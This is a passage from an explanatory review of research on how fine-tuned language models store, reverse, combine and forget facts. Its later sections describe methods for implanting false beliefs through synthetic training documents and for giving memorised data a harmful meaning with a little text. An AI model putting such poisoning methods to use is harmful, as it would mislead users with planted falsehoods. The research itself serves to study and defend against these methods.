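|---|---|---|
| Recall | When it changes between solid and liquid | It turns liquid once it is colder than −10 °C |
| Paraphrase | What cooling past −10 °C does to it | It melts |
| Application | How someone could turn a solid piece into liquid | By chilling the piece to under −10 °C |
| Composition | Whether a vessel made of it would keep its shape with liquid nitrogen inside | No, because the nitrogen is cold enough to melt the vessel |
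| Counterfactual | How its reaction to cold differs from that of a normal metal | It melts |

Two other language models graded each answer in two ways. Strict grading accepts only the conclusion that the question asks for. Lenient grading also accepts an answer that states the relevant fact without answering the question. The difference is the accuracy gap:

accuracy gap = lenient accuracy − strict accuracy

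Suppose a model responds to the question about the vessel with "Zorvathine melts below −10 °C." The answer passes the lenient test because it states a true fact that is the right starting point, but it fails the strict one because it doesn't say whether the vessel would stay solid. If a hypothetical model states the relevant fact in 80 of 100 answers and gives the required conclusion in 53, its accuracy gap is 27 percentage points. The gap needs to be read together with the scores, because a model that has learned nothing has a gap of zero.

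The gap was 26 to 28 points after training on repeated statements and 3 to 4 points after training on varied examples. The result was about the same for both model sizes and, for the smaller model, whether training adjusted all the weights or only a small set of added ones. The questions were fair, since the original model passed the lenient test on only 4% of them without the fact in its prompt and on 91% with it.

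To test whether more training on the repeated sentence would help, the researchers trained the models for 192 steps instead of 24. The models still did well on the recall and paraphrase questions, but did not consistently improve on the other three types.

A more serious worry is that the varied examples included worked consequences, which might have taught the model some of the conclusions the test required. To check this, O'Neill and colleagues trained a model on 24 different recall and paraphrase prompts, with no worked consequences. The gap still fell from 27.4 points to 5.4, so asking for the fact in many ways was enough to help the model use it.

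The cause of a large accuracy gap is less clear. The model may be unable to draw a conclusion from the stored fact. Or repetition may have given it the habit of reciting the sentence whenever Zorvathine comes up, even if it could have worked out what happens to the vessel. The accuracy gap alone isn't enough to distinguish these explanations. The user gets no usable answer in either case, but only in the first is it right to say that the model can't use the fact.

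### Teaching twenty facts in a row

O'Neill and colleagues also taught the smaller model twenty facts one after another, changing the weights permanently after each, and then tested it on the first nineteen. Excluding counterfactual questions, the model answered 1% correctly by the strict standard after training on repeated statements and 46% after training on varied examples. A second set of invented facts gave a similar result, with 2.9% for repeated statements and 36.8% for varied examples.

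A third method, distillation, trains the model to imitate the answers of a copy of itself that has the fact in its prompt. Its results fell between those of the other two methods. Strict accuracy on the earlier facts was 13% when the copy wrote the practice answers. It was 27% or 31%, depending on the version, when the model being trained wrote its own answers and the copy corrected them.

The researchers found that teaching a fact in many wordings did not make the model store it more firmly. They taught the model one fact and then ten others, varying the teaching method for the first fact and for the ten separately. They repeated this with 24 different first facts, keeping the ten later facts the same.

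| | Ten later facts taught by repetition | Ten later facts taught by varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| First fact taught by repetition | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| First fact taught by varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

The percentages are the model's final strict accuracy on the first fact. This accuracy depended on how the model learned the later facts, and the way it had learned the first one made no clear difference. So if a model no longer answers questions about Halvorsen, the cause may be its later training rather than the sentence about her.

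The difference may come mostly from how far the weights move, rather than from variety itself. Repeating one sentence for 24 steps moves the weights further than training on 24 different examples, and larger changes tend to cause more forgetting. O'Neill and colleagues did not control for this. Even with varied examples, the model's score on an unrelated set of maths, general knowledge and formatting questions fell from 81% to 62% after it was taught twenty facts.

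### What remains after every question fails

The researchers then looked at facts about which the model got every question wrong. They measured the log-probability of a sentence stating the fact, which is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to that exact wording. They did this before teaching the fact, straight afterwards and at the end of the series:

share of the gain left = (value at the end − value before) / (value straight after − value before)

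Suppose the Halvorsen sentence has a log-probability of −30 before training, −10 right after it and −16 once the model has learned nineteen other facts. Training raised the log-probability by 20, and 14 of that remains, so the share left is 70%. With repeated statements, the model failed every question about a fact in 54 cases over three runs, and the median share left was 69%. With varied examples, this happened in only three cases.

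In the 54 cases, the model gave 327 wrong answers, and 225 of them contained material from a fact it had learned after the one it was asked about. For example, the model might answer a question about Zorvathine by reciting something about another invented substance. This fits the idea that repetition creates a habit of reciting, so that the model answers almost any question with the newest sentence. The older fact may still have left a trace in the weights.

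So a model that fails a question may still have the fact stored. But if "stored" means that some method can recover the fact, the likelihood the model still gives to a sentence stating it does not prove storage. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only one sentence per fact and did not show that the forgotten answers could be recovered. Measuring a false sentence too would help. If "Signe Halvorsen, architect of the Corvane Tower, was born in Quito" had kept as much of its likelihood as the version with Lima, the model might have retained only the name and the sentence pattern.

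### A list with a meaningless label

Wu, Das and colleagues provide the strongest evidence for repetition in *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025). They made a model learn by rote, then tried to make what it had memorised useful. Most of their experiments used Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has 1.5 billion weights, and they confirmed the main result on seven other models with up to 14 billion.

In the first phase, the model learned 100 invented pairs for each of five relations, such as a person and their mother or a country and its capital. A new, meaningless token separated the two names, with a different token for each relation. A line about Halvorsen might read "Signe Halvorsen zq Lima". After twenty passes over these lines, the model could complete all of them. In the second phase, the researchers fine-tuned the model for one pass on 50 of the 100 pairs, using a single ordinary wording for each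 relation, and then tested it on the other 50.

| Prompt | Right answers after the first phase | Right answers after the second phase |
|---|---|---|
| The wording used in the second phase | 52% | 95% |
| Ten new wordings | 38% | 75% |
| The person's name followed by small talk | 3% | 26% |
| The name alone | 100% | 97% |

The second phase needed little text. For the relation between books and authors, the researchers fine-tuned a model on a single pair in a single wording, for eight passes. The model then correctly answered about three quarters of the questions in wordings it had not seen. More repetition in the first phase improved later results. When the researchers fine-tuned on 50 author pairs, accuracy on new wordings was 35% if the first phase had included three passes of rote learning and 98% if it had included ten.

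The fine-tuning questions were all in English, but the model could also answer in German, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese if the names stayed as they were in the training lines. When the researchers translated the names as well, the model could not retrieve the answers. It could connect a Japanese question to the right list, but it needed the name's original spelling to find the entry.

The bottom two rows of the table are a reason to treat the scores with some caution. Wu and colleagues counted an answer as right if the correct name appeared anywhere in the next 50 tokens. Given only a person's name, the model passed this test almost every time, although it gave the right answer a probability of nearly zero as the very next words. Presumably it was reciting the training line, writing first the meaningless token and then the memorised answer. Even when the name was followed by "Hi! How are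 you doing today?", the model gave the memorised answer in 26% of cases.

Some right answers to real questions may be recitations of this kind. If we treat 26% as a guess rate, correcting for guessing reduces the 75% on new wordings to (0.75 − 0.26) / (1 − 0.26), or about 66%. This rough estimate suggests that most of the right answers depended on the question.

### Understanding or a link to a list

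These results are hard to describe as rote memorisation. A model that names Gene Finley's mother in response to questions it has never seen, including some in other languages, can recall the fact. It learned the fact from a single line repeated many times, so a model can recover from rote learning with a little further training. But several of the team's other experiments suggest that the second phase mainly taught the model what kind of fact the list contained.

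The meaningless token was necessary. When the researchers trained the model on pairs of names without it, the second phase did not improve performance on new wordings. With the token, they could add new pairs to the list after the second phase, and the model also gave high probabilities to the right answers to ordinary questions about those pairs. The second phase seems to connect the token to a type of question, which lets the model answer that type of question about any pair taught with the token.

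Wu and colleagues also gave the same list a harmful meaning. After a model had learned 100 pairs of mothers and children, they fine-tuned it on sentences saying that, in 50 of the pairs, one person was abusing the other. The model extended the accusation to the remaining 50 pairs, while still answering correctly who was whose mother. Nothing in the stored pairs made "mother" a better label than "abuser". The researchers present this as a security risk, since someone could use a small amount of text to give harmless stored data a harmful meaning.

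The model may still know who Finley's mother is. Suppose a person learned two columns of names by heart and found out a week later that the second column listed the mothers. She could then answer questions about all of them, and most people would say she knew the answers. She would also have learned a link between a question and a list. Both descriptions can be true, and the experiment gives no reason to choose between them as long as the claim is about recall.

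The experiment lacks a useful control, though. Wu and colleagues' definition of generalisation requires that a model not produce a fact in response to a question about a different relation. For example, a model asked where Gene Finley studied shouldn't name Finley's mother. But the unrelated prompts in the experiment were about the weather, the weekend and favourite colours, so a model that answered every serious question about Finley with the mother's name would have passed.

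The evidence for understanding is weaker if understanding requires using the fact. The model could combine two memorised facts in at most 36% of cases, compared with 95% when both facts were in the prompt, and it did worse on reversed questions. *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (2026) reports a wider gap. Models with up to 8 billion weights recalled 98 to 100% of the facts researchers had taught them, but when there were at least 100 facts to learn, they correctly answered only 8 to 18% of questions that chained facts together.

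Recall does not guarantee that further training will work either. In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) made new relations from facts that models already had by replacing the original answers with arbitrary labels, such as animals. If "zebra" stands for Asia, a model that labels Munich "zebra" has in effect put Munich in Asia. They call facts "active" if they help the model with examples it was not trained on, and "inert" if the model can recall them but not use them for such examples. Whether a relation generalised depended less on recall than on how easily a simple probe could read the pattern from the model's activations before fine-tuning. By this standard, the pairs that Wu and colleagues taught were active for answering new questions, but they might be inert for another task.

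### Why the biographies and the lists gave different results

Both teams had a model learn facts by repetition, fine-tuned it on questions about half of them and tested it on the rest. Allen-Zhu and Li's models failed, while Wu and colleagues' succeeded. One of several possible reasons is that Allen-Zhu and Li's models had been trained only on biographies, whereas Wu and colleagues' had finished ordinary pretraining and could already answer questions about real mothers and capitals. As with the celebrities, that earlier training may have helped with new names.

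The layout of the text was different too. The biographies put other facts between the name and most of the answers, while the lists put only one token there. This distance may have mattered, since birth dates came directly after the name and were the one kind of fact that the model trained on single biographies could often give. The lists were also much shorter, with 100 pairs each, while the biographies covered 100,000 people. We can't tell from the two experiments which of these differences mattered most.

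They do agree that rewording helps. For comparison, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned the same model in the ordinary way, without a meaningless token. With one wording per relation, it answered at most 55% of newly worded questions correctly, even after ten passes, but with ten wordings it reached 91% after a single pass. Training on a labelled list can therefore make up for a lack of varied wordings, but it did not do much better than training on varied wordings.

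### From invented facts to real training

It is unclear how much of this applies to the pretraining of a large model. When Chang and colleagues inserted invented passages into the pretraining of OLMo, exact repetition at first raised the probability of the key phrases more than paraphrasing did. The gain from repetition then faded faster, and by the end the two methods were about level. This is a much smaller difference than that between 9.7% and 96.6%. Chang and colleagues measured the probability of a phrase in a sentence rather than answers to questions, but that may not be the only reason the results differ.

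*Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that paraphrasing helps only when each training step uses a small batch of passages. Allen-Zhu and Li used batches of 96 sequences, and O'Neill and colleagues trained on one example at a time, whereas OLMo's pretraining used batches of 2,048. A method that works well in fine-tuning may therefore do little in pretraining.

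Lee and colleagues also used more complicated material than birthplaces, collecting 36 computer science papers, court opinions and medical case reports that appeared too late to be in their models' training text. Besides paraphrasing these, they had another model explain them in the style of a blog, a textbook and a question-and-answer site. Each version of the training text contained the same number of tokens about the documents. The table gives the share of multiple-choice questions that a model with 7 billion weights answered correctly when the researchers resumed its original pretraining as faithfully as they could.

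| Training text | Facts stated in the documents | Conclusions that need one or more of those facts |
|---|---|---|
| None of this material | 34.3% | 41.3% |
| The original documents, repeated | 37.2% | 42.1% |
| The originals and nine paraphrases of each | 37.5% | 41.7% |
| Originals, paraphrases and explanations | 40.3% | 49.2% |
| Explanations only | 42.3% | 50.9% |

Paraphrases made almost no difference here, but explanations helped, even with facts that the original documents stated directly. The explanations contained the exact wording of the answers less often than the originals did, so copying is unlikely to be the reason. In a similar experiment with models of different sizes, explanations helped the model with 1 billion weights only a little, and the benefit increased with size up to the largest model, which had 32 billion. Wu's largest model had 14 billion weights and O'Neill's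 had 8 billion, so their results may not apply to the much larger commercial models.

Invented facts like Halvorsen's birthplace are also unusual because nothing else the model has learned depends on them, and usually nothing contradicts them. Wu and colleagues instead taught their model false answers to real questions, such as that Paris is the capital of Germany. For 37% of the facts it had known, the model then gave both the true answer and the false one.

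Real documents avoid this isolation, but they bring back the problem of guessing. The model that Lee and colleagues tested chose the right answer to more than a third of the questions before it had seen any of the material. The most effective training text raised its accuracy by only 8 percentage points on the stated facts and about 10 on the conclusions.

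## Experiments that vary how the fact is asked for

The experiments with invented biographies and substances mostly compared ways of teaching a fact. A researcher can also teach the fact in one fixed way and ask questions that are less and less like the training text. For Signe Halvorsen, the researcher could ask who designed the Corvane Tower, then which country its architect was born in, then roughly how long a flight from Oslo to her birthplace would take.

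### Turning a statement round

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) reported the best-known failure of this kind in *The Reversal Curse*. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on sentences about invented celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". The name always came before the description for some celebrities and after it for others. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings.

After training with the description first, the model gave the right name for 96.7% of new prompts that contained the description, but gave the right description for only 0.1% of prompts that contained the name. After training with the name first, it gave the right description 50% of the time when prompted with the name. When prompted with the description, it never gave the right name, and assigned that name no higher probability than a random one. Rewording the facts, which had helped a lot with the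 invented biographies, did not help here because all 30 wordings kept the name and description in the same order.

The team found a smaller gap for real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. For example, it could say that Tom Cruise's mother was Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but often failed to name her son. Both models are long out of date, but in 2026 researchers trained newer small models on facts in one order and still got scores near zero when they tested the other order.

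The training procedure explains why. Here is what happens during training on "Signe Halvorsen, architect of the Corvane Tower, was born in Lima."

1. At the very start, the model has no earlier words to go on, and the training step makes "Signe" a likelier way to begin a text.
2. After "Signe Halvorsen, architect of the", the right continuation is "Corvane Tower", so the step makes the tower more likely after the name.
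3. After "Corvane Tower", the right continuation is "was born in" and then "Lima". The name is already part of the input by now, and it never comes up again as the right answer.

So training directly raises this probability:

p("Corvane Tower" | "Signe Halvorsen, architect of the")

The reversed question depends on a different one:

p("Signe Halvorsen" | "Who designed the Corvane Tower?")

A change in the weights could happen to make both the forward and the reverse answer more likely, but nothing in the loss requires it. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (Jeon, Shin and colleagues, 2026) gives this explanation and describes an earlier proof for a very simple one-layer model. In that model, training on "A is B" strengthens the link from A to B until the forward answer is almost certain, while the reverse answer never becomes more likely than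 a random guess.

The problem is specific to facts stored in the weights. Lampinen and colleagues (2025) found that models answer reversed questions far better when the statements are in the prompt than after fine-tuning on the same statements. The failure after fine-tuning is therefore not due to a general inability to reverse a statement.

### Word order or the meaning of the relation

A model might still fail because it has not learned that "father of" and "son of" describe the same relation from opposite ends. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, found a way to separate this explanation from the one about word order. They trained small models from scratch on text about invented families. For thousands of families, the text contained both "A is the father of B" and "B is the son of A", so the models could learn how the two relations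 fit together. For the families in the test, it contained only "A is the father of B". The researchers then asked questions like these:

| Question | Answer | Needs the inverse relation | Keeps the trained order |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Who is the son of A?" | B | Yes | Yes |
| "Who is the father of B?" | A | No | No |

In the best settings, the models correctly answered more than 95% of questions that used the inverse relation, such as the one about the son, which suggests that they had little trouble with inverse relations. They did far worse when the question reversed the trained order, even if it used the same word as the training sentence.

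The researchers found the same gap with relations such as "friend of", which are identical in both directions, so misunderstanding an inverse relation cannot explain the gap. The gap almost disappeared for people's jobs, which the text stated in both orders, such as "chef is the job of A" and "A's job is chef".

This is good evidence that word order causes the failure, at least in small models. The models had learned from thousands of families that the relation can be reversed, but they still could not reverse it for a new family whose sentence they had learned in only one order. Zhu and colleagues did not repeat the word-order comparison on a model with ordinary pretraining.

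### Sentences that add no information

An obvious remedy is to write every fact in both orders. But then a right answer to the reversed question shows only that the model learned a sentence in that order. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, tried to get the same result without reversed sentences. They randomly matched real first names to make 100 married couples and fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, on three kinds of statement:

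- "The name of Alice's husband is Bob", which they repeated six times
- "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice"
- "The name of Bob is Bob"

Only the first of these gives new information, yet the model then correctly answered about half of the questions of the form "The wife of Bob is?" A model trained only on who each woman's husband was got almost none right.

Ma and colleagues prove a result about a one-layer model that suggests why empty statements help. The model's weights work like a table of links between names. Among the tables that fit the text, training tends to settle on the one with the smallest nuclear norm, a measure of size that is lower when the rows follow the same pattern. A simplified case with one couple shows the effect. Each number is the strength of the link from the name in the question to the name in the answer.

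| | Question about Alice | Question about Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Answer "Alice" | 1 | x |
| Answer "Bob" | 1 | 1 |

The training text fixes three of the numbers and leaves x open. The 1 in the lower left is the fact that Alice's husband is Bob, and the other two come from the statements that Alice is Alice and Bob is Bob. If x is 0, the norm is √5 (about 2.24). If x is 1, the rows are identical and the norm is 2, so training favours a table that also links Bob back to Alice. Without those two identity statements, the table needs only the 1 in the lower left. Its norm is then 1 if x is 0 and 2 if x is 1, so training leaves the link out.

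In a real language model, the remedy is fragile. It did not work at all when the researchers replaced the statement about Alice's husband with the more natural "The name of Alice is Alice". The model also learned at first to repeat the name in the question, because the right answer to "The wife of Alice's husband is?" already appears there. As a result, it completed "The wife of Bob is" with "Bob".

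The length of the names mattered too. When the names were numbers such as "34", each a single token long, the model answered nearly all the reversed questions correctly. With three-token names, such as "Catalina", it answered 10% correctly. "Signe Halvorsen" is probably longer than three tokens, so the remedy might not help much with questions about her.

### Making the first item a prediction target

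Other remedies change the training task. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compares two of these with ordinary next-token training. The first uses BERT, which learns to fill gaps using the words on both sides. The second is for models that process text from left to right, in this case Google's Gemma-3 4B. The researchers put a copy of the sentence with words missing before the full sentence, and computed the loss only on the full sentence. If the copy reads "____ is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", the title is already in the input when the model predicts "Daphne Barrington".

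The models were tested on the celebrities Berglund used and on nonsense comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". In the training text, the tested facts appeared in only one order, while many other facts appeared in both.

| Training | Reversed questions about celebrities | Reversed nonsense comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | About 0% | About 0% |
| BERT, filling gaps | 86.4% | 60.2% |
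| Gemma-3, with gaps in a first copy | 45.0% | 16.7% |
| Filling gaps, but never where the first item stands | 0% | 0% |

BERT and Gemma-3 differ in much more than their training task, so the table can't show which task is better. The last row is the most informative. The models still practised filling gaps and could use the words on both sides, but they never had to predict the first item, and they could no longer answer reversed questions.

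In a further test, Coda-Forno and colleagues never hid the second item. The model then could not produce it even in the original order, although it had been in the input at every training step. A model does not learn to output a word just because the word is in its input. The same may be true of chatbots, because instruction tuning usually computes the loss only on the response. A fact that appears only in users' requests may influence the responses without the model learning to state it.

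The same principle fits the experiment with married couples, since Alice is a right answer in "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice". But Alice is also a right answer in "The name of Alice is Alice", and that sentence did not help. Practice in predicting the first item seems to be necessary but not always enough.

### One fact or two entries

A model that answers both the original and the reversed question may have stored one fact that it can retrieve in either direction. It would get the same score if it had instead learned two separate links, much as a bilingual dictionary has an English–Norwegian half and a Norwegian–English half.

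Coda-Forno and colleagues used false sentences to rule out the possibility that the repaired models merely associate two names, whatever the question. After training on "femp are more dangerous than glon", the successful models never completed "glon are more dangerous than" with "femp".

The researchers then compared the models' activations at the point where each answer was due. They reasoned that if a model had stored a single fact, its activations for the original and reversed questions should be more alike than those for two unrelated facts. Averaged over 20 facts, the activations for the original and reversed questions were far apart. The team also tested whether they differed in a consistent way. They subtracted the activations for each reversed fact from those for the original, and trained a probe to distinguish the result from the difference between two different facts. For Gemma-3,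 the probe could not tell a fact and its reverse from two unrelated facts. For BERT, it mainly confused them with two facts about the same subject. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the models behave as if they had stored each direction separately.

The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence from the scores. At the point of measurement, the model is about to output "Signe Halvorsen" in one case and "Corvane Tower" in the other, so its activations would have to differ even if both answers came from the same stored fact. The probe could detect only linear patterns, as the researchers note, and the paper is inconsistent about which kind of training groups facts more strongly by subject.

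Jeon and colleagues reach what looks like the opposite conclusion. They studied masked diffusion models, which generate text by filling gaps in any order. In their one-layer version, the support that a word B gives to the answer A is a product:

support for A = α × Y

Y is the stored strength of the link from B to A, regardless of where the words are in the sentence. α is the amount of attention given to B in the calculation at the gap, and it depends on the positions of B and the gap. If a model learns to fill the gap in "____ designed the Corvane Tower", Y increases, which also helps it fill the gap in "The Corvane Tower was designed by ____".

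To test this, the researchers trained one-layer models on pairs of letters in one order only. On sequences of ten tokens, the gap-filling model answered 43% of the reversed questions correctly, while a next-token model answered none. Encoding word positions in a way that made Y depend on position too lowered the gap-filling model's score to 11.5%. Another encoding, which kept Y the same and made α especially similar in both orders, raised it to 99.8%. The researchers also found signs of the same mechanism in LLaDA, a full-sized diffusion model.

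These results are compatible with a repaired model that holds two entries, one for each direction, and uses each in several kinds of sentence. Jeon and colleagues show that the link from the tower to the architect can work in two word orders. The link from the architect to the tower has its own Y, and the model may have learned it separately.

The difference would matter if the fact changed. Suppose a researcher retrained the model to answer "Maren Tveit" when asked who designed the Corvane Tower. If the model still named the Corvane Tower when asked what Halvorsen designed, the two directions would be separate in practice. Two right answers show that a model can recall a fact in both directions, but not that correcting one answer will also correct the other.

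### Two-step questions without written reasoning

When a model has to name the country where Signe Halvorsen was born, it matters whether it is allowed to reason in writing. If it is, it can first output "She was born in Lima". "Lima" is then part of the text that the model continues, and it only has to work out which country Lima is in. If the model has to answer at once, it must obtain "Lima" and use it within the calculation that produces "Peru".

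Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, tested whether models could combine two invented facts, such as who a person's spouse was and where that spouse was born. They fine-tuned models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on the facts and then asked where each person's spouse was born. The models could answer when they wrote out their reasoning. When they answered directly, they did no better than chance if the two facts had come from separate training documents, but they could combine facts that had appeared together in one training document or in the prompt.

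The researchers later found that models could sometimes combine two facts without writing out their reasoning when only one fact was invented and the other was common knowledge. The Halvorsen question is of this easier kind, so a right answer would show that the model can connect a new fact to one it had learned well, but not that it can combine two facts from the same fine-tuning text.

A failure is also hard to interpret. The models in these experiments could recall each fact separately, so they had stored the facts. One plausible explanation, similar to the one for reversed questions, is that training on "Lima is in Peru" gives a model practice in producing "Peru" when "Lima" is in the input, but when the model answers a two-step question without writing out the first step, "Lima" never appears in the input. Patching experiments, which replace activations during a run, have also linked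 some of these failures to when during the calculation the intermediate answer becomes available. Ma and colleagues note that other researchers first devised the empty "A is A" statements to help models with two-step questions.

A model may correctly answer a two-step question about real facts without taking both steps. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang et al., 2024) gives the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The intended steps are to recall that she was born in 1984, then that the United States hosted the Games that year. But a model could also answer "United States" because she is American, or because the country's name often appears near hers in text.

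The researchers removed questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training, along with those that a model could guess. They then looked at questions for which a model answered correctly when asked for each fact separately. The best models combined the facts without writing anything down about 80% of the time when the intermediate answer was a country, but only about 5% of the time when it was a year. A single average over both kinds of question would have hidden this difference.

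Later models do better. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, tested them in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning on natural facts* (2026). One question asks which element's atomic number is the age at which Nikola Tesla died. The answer is radon, since Tesla died at 86, and nothing about Tesla would lead a model to guess it. Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of the two-step questions correctly without written reasoning, while GPT-4 answered about 10% correctly. So a failure in a small fine-tuned model is not evidence that language models in general cannot combine facts internally.

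Scores with and without written reasoning measure different things. A model that needs to write "Lima" before it can say "Peru" still uses the stored fact in the sense defined at the start, but it is less likely to use that fact when nothing prompts it to write the city down.

### Teaching a model that cakes bake at 450°F

Questions can differ much more from the training text than this. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) taught 24 false statements of varying plausibility to Llama 3.3 70B. They then tested whether the statements affected the model's answers on related subjects, and whether it gave them up when challenged.

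| Kind of statement | Example |
|---|---|
| About events after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025 |
| About events before it ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV tour in 2022 |
| Subtly false | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Obviously false | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

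They expanded each statement into a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which it was true. They compared three ways of getting the statements into the model, one at a time. The first was a system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation). Another model wrote 20 persuasive versions, and the researchers used the most effective. The second was AlphaEdit, which links a subject to a new answer by calculating a direct change to the weights. The third was fine-tuning the model on 40,000 generated documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, written as if the statement were true, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages.

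One of the false statements was that cakes normally bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. To test how widely the model applied this statement, the researchers set three kinds of task that didn't mention it. They asked for code for a smart oven, which would require the model to choose a temperature. They asked about safety rules in commercial bakeries, which depend on how hot the ovens get. They also asked for a rough estimate of what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment, reasoning that hotter ovens wear out sooner.

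Another model judged whether each answer fitted the false statement or the truth, and the researchers left out answers that did not clearly fit either. The system prompts and the documents often led to answers that fitted the false statement, though less so when the statement was obviously false. AlphaEdit rarely did. Fine-tuning on documents written only in English also changed answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean. As in the experiments on varied training examples, paraphrases of one description worked about as well as varied documents for direct questions, but much worse for indirect ones.

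After fine-tuning on documents alone, the model also brought up the false statement in answers on distantly related subjects. The researchers reduced this side effect by adding the web pages and by starting each document with a special marker that the model did not have to predict. Indirect questions can miss the side effect, so a tester who doesn't also ask about distantly related subjects could mistake a habit of mentioning 450°F for an ability to work out its consequences.

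### Challenging the false statement

The system prompts and the documents had similar effects until the researchers challenged the model. In one case, they taught it that Kansas voters had narrowly approved an amendment removing abortion protections in August 2022, when in fact 59% had voted against it. They then told the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense. The model given a persuasive system prompt now said that voters had rejected the amendment, but the model fine-tuned on documents still said they had approved it.

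The model also kept treating most statements taught through documents as true when the researchers asked it to find errors in a text that repeated them, and when another model argued against them for four turns. Longer reasoning made little difference when the researchers tested six of the statements on Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason in writing. In one answer, it noted that 350°F was common advice for cakes, considered both that and the 450°F it had been taught, and settled on 450°F.

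The team also checked whether the fine-tuned model might only be pretending. They told an unmodified model to pretend that a false statement was true, then put it in situations where a false answer would cause real harm. It often gave the true answer instead. On statements that were subtly false or about past events, the fine-tuned model gave the false answer much more often than the unmodified model did.

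The fine-tuned model used a false inverse cube law of gravity to solve physics problems. Under this law, doubling the distance between two objects would cut the force between them to an eighth, rather than to a quarter as it really does. The law even affected the model's estimates of how likely astronomers were to find planets around other stars. But when the researchers asked it to criticise a text that stated the law, it could identify the law as false. When the model had to choose between true and false descriptions shown side by side, it also generally rejected the obviously false ones.

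### Comparing false statements with ordinary facts

Slocum and colleagues also trained a probe on the model's activations to separate true from false statements about general knowledge, then applied it to the statements they had taught the model. When they had taught these through system prompts or fine-tuning on documents, the probe mostly classified the false version as true and the true version as false. The obviously false statements were again an exception.

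This left open whether some other pattern set the taught statements apart. The researchers therefore taught 20 false and 20 true statements to a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and trained new probes to separate the false from the true. These probes detected most of the false statements when tested on subjects they had not been trained on, but missed all of those about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

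A successful probe does not prove that the model "disbelieves" a statement. The generated documents used words expressing surprise more often than ordinary web pages, and the researchers suspect that the probe partly relied on such quirks. Teaching the model true statements in the same way partly controls for this, since a probe that only detected generated text would have flagged those too.

### Has the model earned the word "belief"?

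Slocum and colleagues measure "belief depth", which they define as how closely a taught claim behaves like a fact learned in ordinary pretraining. "Knows" would be the wrong word for a false claim, such as that cakes normally bake at 450°F. "Believes" is also a human term, and the experiments only partly support using it.

The indirect tasks are the best evidence that the model learned more than a sentence to recite. Being able to recite "450°F" would not explain why its answers about bakery safety changed. Resistance to argument is more ambiguous, because a fixed habit of repeating a sentence would also survive an argument, and people who hold a belief for good reasons give it up when they meet strong evidence against it.

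The fine-tuned models did respond to some kinds of evidence. They often dropped the false statement when a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the truth. Unmodified models dropped the truth about as readily when the search returned the false account. So in this test the models held the taught statements about as firmly as their ordinary knowledge, as the researchers' definition requires, though that knowledge was itself easy to dislodge.

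The way the models acquired the statements is less like how people form beliefs. In one version, the researchers began every training document with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. The notice made little difference except for the obviously false statements, although the models could easily recognise the documents as false when asked about them. A person who read thousands of articles with that warning at the top would probably not believe them.

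The gravity case is the clearest reason for caution. The model gets physics problems wrong, but it doesn't defend the inverse cube law when asked to check a text. Saying that it "believes" the law would mislead a reader about the text check, and saying that it doesn't would mislead them about the physics problems. People can be inconsistent too, but an accurate description of this model has to specify the task. In the Kansas vote case, "believes" is a good guide to the model's answers across many tasks, and it is a reasonable shorthand once a writer has listed those tasks.

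Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, say that a model "believes" a fact only in the sense that it behaves as if it does. They trained an 8-billion-weight model on documents about thousands of false facts, with each fact given in a marked part of the prompt. They wanted the model to treat any new fact in that position as its own knowledge. One test fact was that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas. On simple questions about false facts the model had not been trained on, the share of answers that followed the false fact without citing the prompt rose from 9% to 86%.

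Sutradhar and Roger then rewarded the model for following the false fact without saying where it came from. The score on several tests went up again, but the researchers warn that this training makes the score harder to trust. The reward depended on nearly the same behaviour they used to measure belief, so the model may only have learned to stop mentioning the prompt.

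## Evidence from inside the model

Suppose a model fine-tuned on the Halvorsen sentence answers "Lima", "Peru" and "Spanish" to held-out questions about her, and gives none of these answers about Maren Tveit. This is strong evidence that the model learned something from the sentence. Premise (5) includes the further claim that the stored fact produced the answers, which anyone with the model's weights can investigate directly. They can record the activations while the model answers and check whether the fact is there, or change the activations and check whether the answer changes.

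At every layer, a language model holds one list of numbers for each token of the prompt. Gemma-3-4B, for example, has 34 layers and 2,560 numbers in each list. These numbers, called activations, form a grid with a column for each token and a row for each layer. Each layer adds to the numbers in the lists from the layer below. A step called attention carries information between columns, but only from earlier tokens to later ones. The model turns the list at the top of the last column into probabilities for the next token.

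In the question "What is the birthplace of the architect Signe Halvorsen?", the name takes up several columns, and the model produces the answer from the last column of the question. If the answer depends on the stored fact, the activations somewhere between the name and the answer must differ from those for an architect born in another city.

### What a probe shows

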